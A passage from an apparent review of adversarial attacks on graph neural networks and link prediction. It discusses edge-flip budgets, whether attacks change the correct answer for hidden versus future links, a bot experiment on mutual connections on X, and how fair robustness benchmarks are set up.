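Some researchers drop the extra constraints and limit only the number of edges the attacker can flip. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues did this in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), where they designed an attack for each of seven published defences. Most of the defences were little or no better than a plain GCN.

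They give three reasons for leaving out the degree-distribution test. The degree distribution is only one, fairly arbitrary, way of telling two graphs apart. It describes the whole graph and has no clear connection to the label of a particular node. And the 2019 meta-gradient attack was almost as effective when it had to pass the test, so enforcing the test is like adding one more weak defence. They also wanted results comparable with earlier papers, many of which limit only the number of changes.

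Their case against the degree test is strong, and later results from Jo and colleagues support it, but it doesn't show that limiting the number of flips is enough. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe unnoticeability as a stand-in for the requirement that the label stays the same, and the synthetic graphs show that a limit on flips can be a very poor stand-in. The complaint that a global property has no clear connection to one node's label applies equally to a global budget. With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, an attacker may flip 263 edges, all of them at one paper with four citations.

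Günnemann, who helped introduce the degree test in 2018, co-wrote both this paper and the one by Gosch and colleagues. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted to know how easily a defence breaks in the worst case, and for that purpose a constraint the attacker can get around is only a nuisance. Judging whether a changed prediction is wrong requires knowing what the right answer is after the attack.

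### Hidden links and future links

In link prediction, the right answer depends on whether the predictor is inferring missing links or forecasting future ones. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) treats these as separate tasks. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, framed the problem as forecasting.

The tests on DeepWalk, SEAL and the graph autoencoders all concern missing links. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, for instance, divides a network's links into those the predictor can observe and those it can't, and takes its target from the second group. The target link exists before the attack, and the attacker may not alter that pair. However many other links the attacker flips, the two nodes are still joined, just as two proteins that bind still do so if every other entry in the database is falsified.

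So a wrong prediction about a hidden link is always an error about whether the link exists, whatever the budget, but the error may come from the altered graph rather than from a flaw in the predictor. The synthetic recipe can be used to tell these cases apart. Suppose x is the node with three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, y is known to belong to x's class, and the record doesn't show whether x and y are joined. On the clean graph, the best estimate of the probability that they are joined is 0.61%. After the attacker has added the three edges at x, it is 0.29%, because, judging by the altered graph, x probably belongs to the other class.

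The right answer for x and y hasn't changed, but a predictor that halves its score is responding correctly to the evidence it has. A better model wouldn't help, because the operator would need cleaner data. Gosch and colleagues didn't run this calculation for links, and the link attacks in the earlier sections have no such benchmark, so it is unclear how many of the successful attacks would also have fooled the best possible predictor.

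A future link is different, because the answer is still open when the attacker acts. Adding common neighbours could make the link more likely in fact, in which case a higher score is partly correct. That argument needs three premises:

1. The two nodes have not yet linked, or decided not to, when the flips take place.
2. The flips are real events, such as one person following another, and not just false entries in the operator's data.
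3. Events of this kind affect whether the two nodes link.

If any of them fails, the flips leave the truth alone, as with a hidden link.

### A friend recommendation

Suppose Tom wants a platform to suggest his account to Maya, who has never heard of him, so he persuades Paul, whom Maya follows, to follow him. The first two premises hold, since Maya hasn't decided anything yet and Paul really does follow Tom. The third premise is empirical, and an experiment has now tested it.

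In *The invisible handshake*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) ran bot accounts on X that looked like ordinary people. A bot first got some real users to follow it. It then followed people who followed one of those users, so that they could see a mutual connection on the bot's profile. For a control group, the researchers broke the connection beforehand by briefly blocking and unblocking that user. People who could see one mutual connection were 35% more likely to follow the bot back.

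The third premise therefore holds, at least on X, but the effect is modest. If 10% of people like Maya would follow Tom back without a mutual connection, about 13.5% would with one, so the connection changes the decision of about 35 in 1,000 such people. If the platform's predictor had given Tom 10% and now gives him 50%, then 3.5 points of the rise reflect the real change and the other 36.5 are error caused by the attack.

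A predictor may well overreact like this. In the same experiment, the effect was much smaller than the rate at which friends of friends connect in ordinary network data. People with a mutual friend often also share interests or meet at the same parties, and a predictor trained on past friendships learns the combined effect of all of this. Tom has obtained the mutual connection without the shared interests, but the predictor scores him as if he had both.

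Whether the right answer has changed also depends on whether the platform gives a yes-or-no prediction or a ranking. If it predicts whether Maya will follow Tom, the best answer is still no. If it ranks accounts by how likely she is to follow them, Tom should now be above an account with a 12% chance. Attacks on recommenders usually aim to change the ranking, so even a small real effect on the chance of a link can mean that some rankings counted as successful attacks are correct.

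Larger budgets make the problem worse. The experiment tested a single mutual connection, and its paper, *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, reports a larger effect when the person had interacted more with the mutual contact. If each further connection also multiplied the chance by 1.35, five connections would raise it from 10% to 45%. Nobody has shown that the effect compounds, but a budget equal to the summed degree of two nodes could easily allow an attacker to add five common neighbours.

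Not every attack on a social network meets the premises. SAVAGE's attacker can't change whom other people follow, and the target doesn't follow the new accounts. Unless she already follows one of the existing accounts the attacker controls, she never sees the mutual connection that the experiment tested, so a high score for the attacker's account is a mistake.

The experiments on snapshots and interaction streams take the right answers from the clean data, which assumes that the attack doesn't change them. If an attack deletes a link between two employees in March, the test still uses the April emails that the company recorded without that deletion. This is sound if the attacker falsified the log, but if the attacker changed who talked to whom, the April emails might have been different, and some predictions marked wrong would have been right. T-SPEAR's fakes could fit either case, because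 a fake Wikipedia edit may be a false entry or a real edit from a stolen account.

### What a fair test needs

Even when the right answer is settled, the measured strength of an attack depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks on node classification under one procedure, with more than 453,000 experiments on six graphs. They ask researchers to tune the target model as an operator would, average over several random splits of the data, include different kinds of target node, and test models with and without defences.

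Attack success depended heavily on the choice of targets. Many papers copy a sampling method that takes 10 nodes the model classifies confidently, 10 that it barely gets right and 20 at random. Such samples contain few high-degree nodes (nodes with many edges). When Ngo and colleagues targeted high-degree nodes, the attacks fooled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of them. The attack on SEAL showed the same pattern for links.

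On Cora and Citeseer, properly tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings, and for one pairing of attack and model the success rate differed by about 15% on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the model more robust.

They also added a baseline that needs little compute. It changes edges at nodes chosen by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. On the three graphs where neighbouring nodes are alike, it was the weakest method against undefended models, but against defended models it came first in 19 of 45 settings for evasion and 18 of 45 for poisoning. The lead of many sophisticated attacks depends on the target model being undefended.

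Ngo and colleagues' benchmark leaves out attacks designed around a particular defence, on the grounds that in practice neither side knows the other's method. Under those rules the best defence was GNNGuard, which filters out edges between dissimilar nodes. It held the average success rate of a single flip to 5.0% for evasion and 5.9% for poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead attacked seven defences, including GNNGuard, with full knowledge of how they worked, and all seven lost much of the robustness their inventors had reported. The benchmark's figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know how the defence works, so an operator who publishes the method can't rely on them.

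Tests on links also need to hide the kind of link that the predictor will face. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods on links that formed later and on links removed at random from the same networks. On nearly all networks the methods scored higher on the future links, and the two tests ranked the methods differently. An attack may therefore do better or worse against a model predicting future links than against one predicting randomly hidden links, even with the same model and budget.
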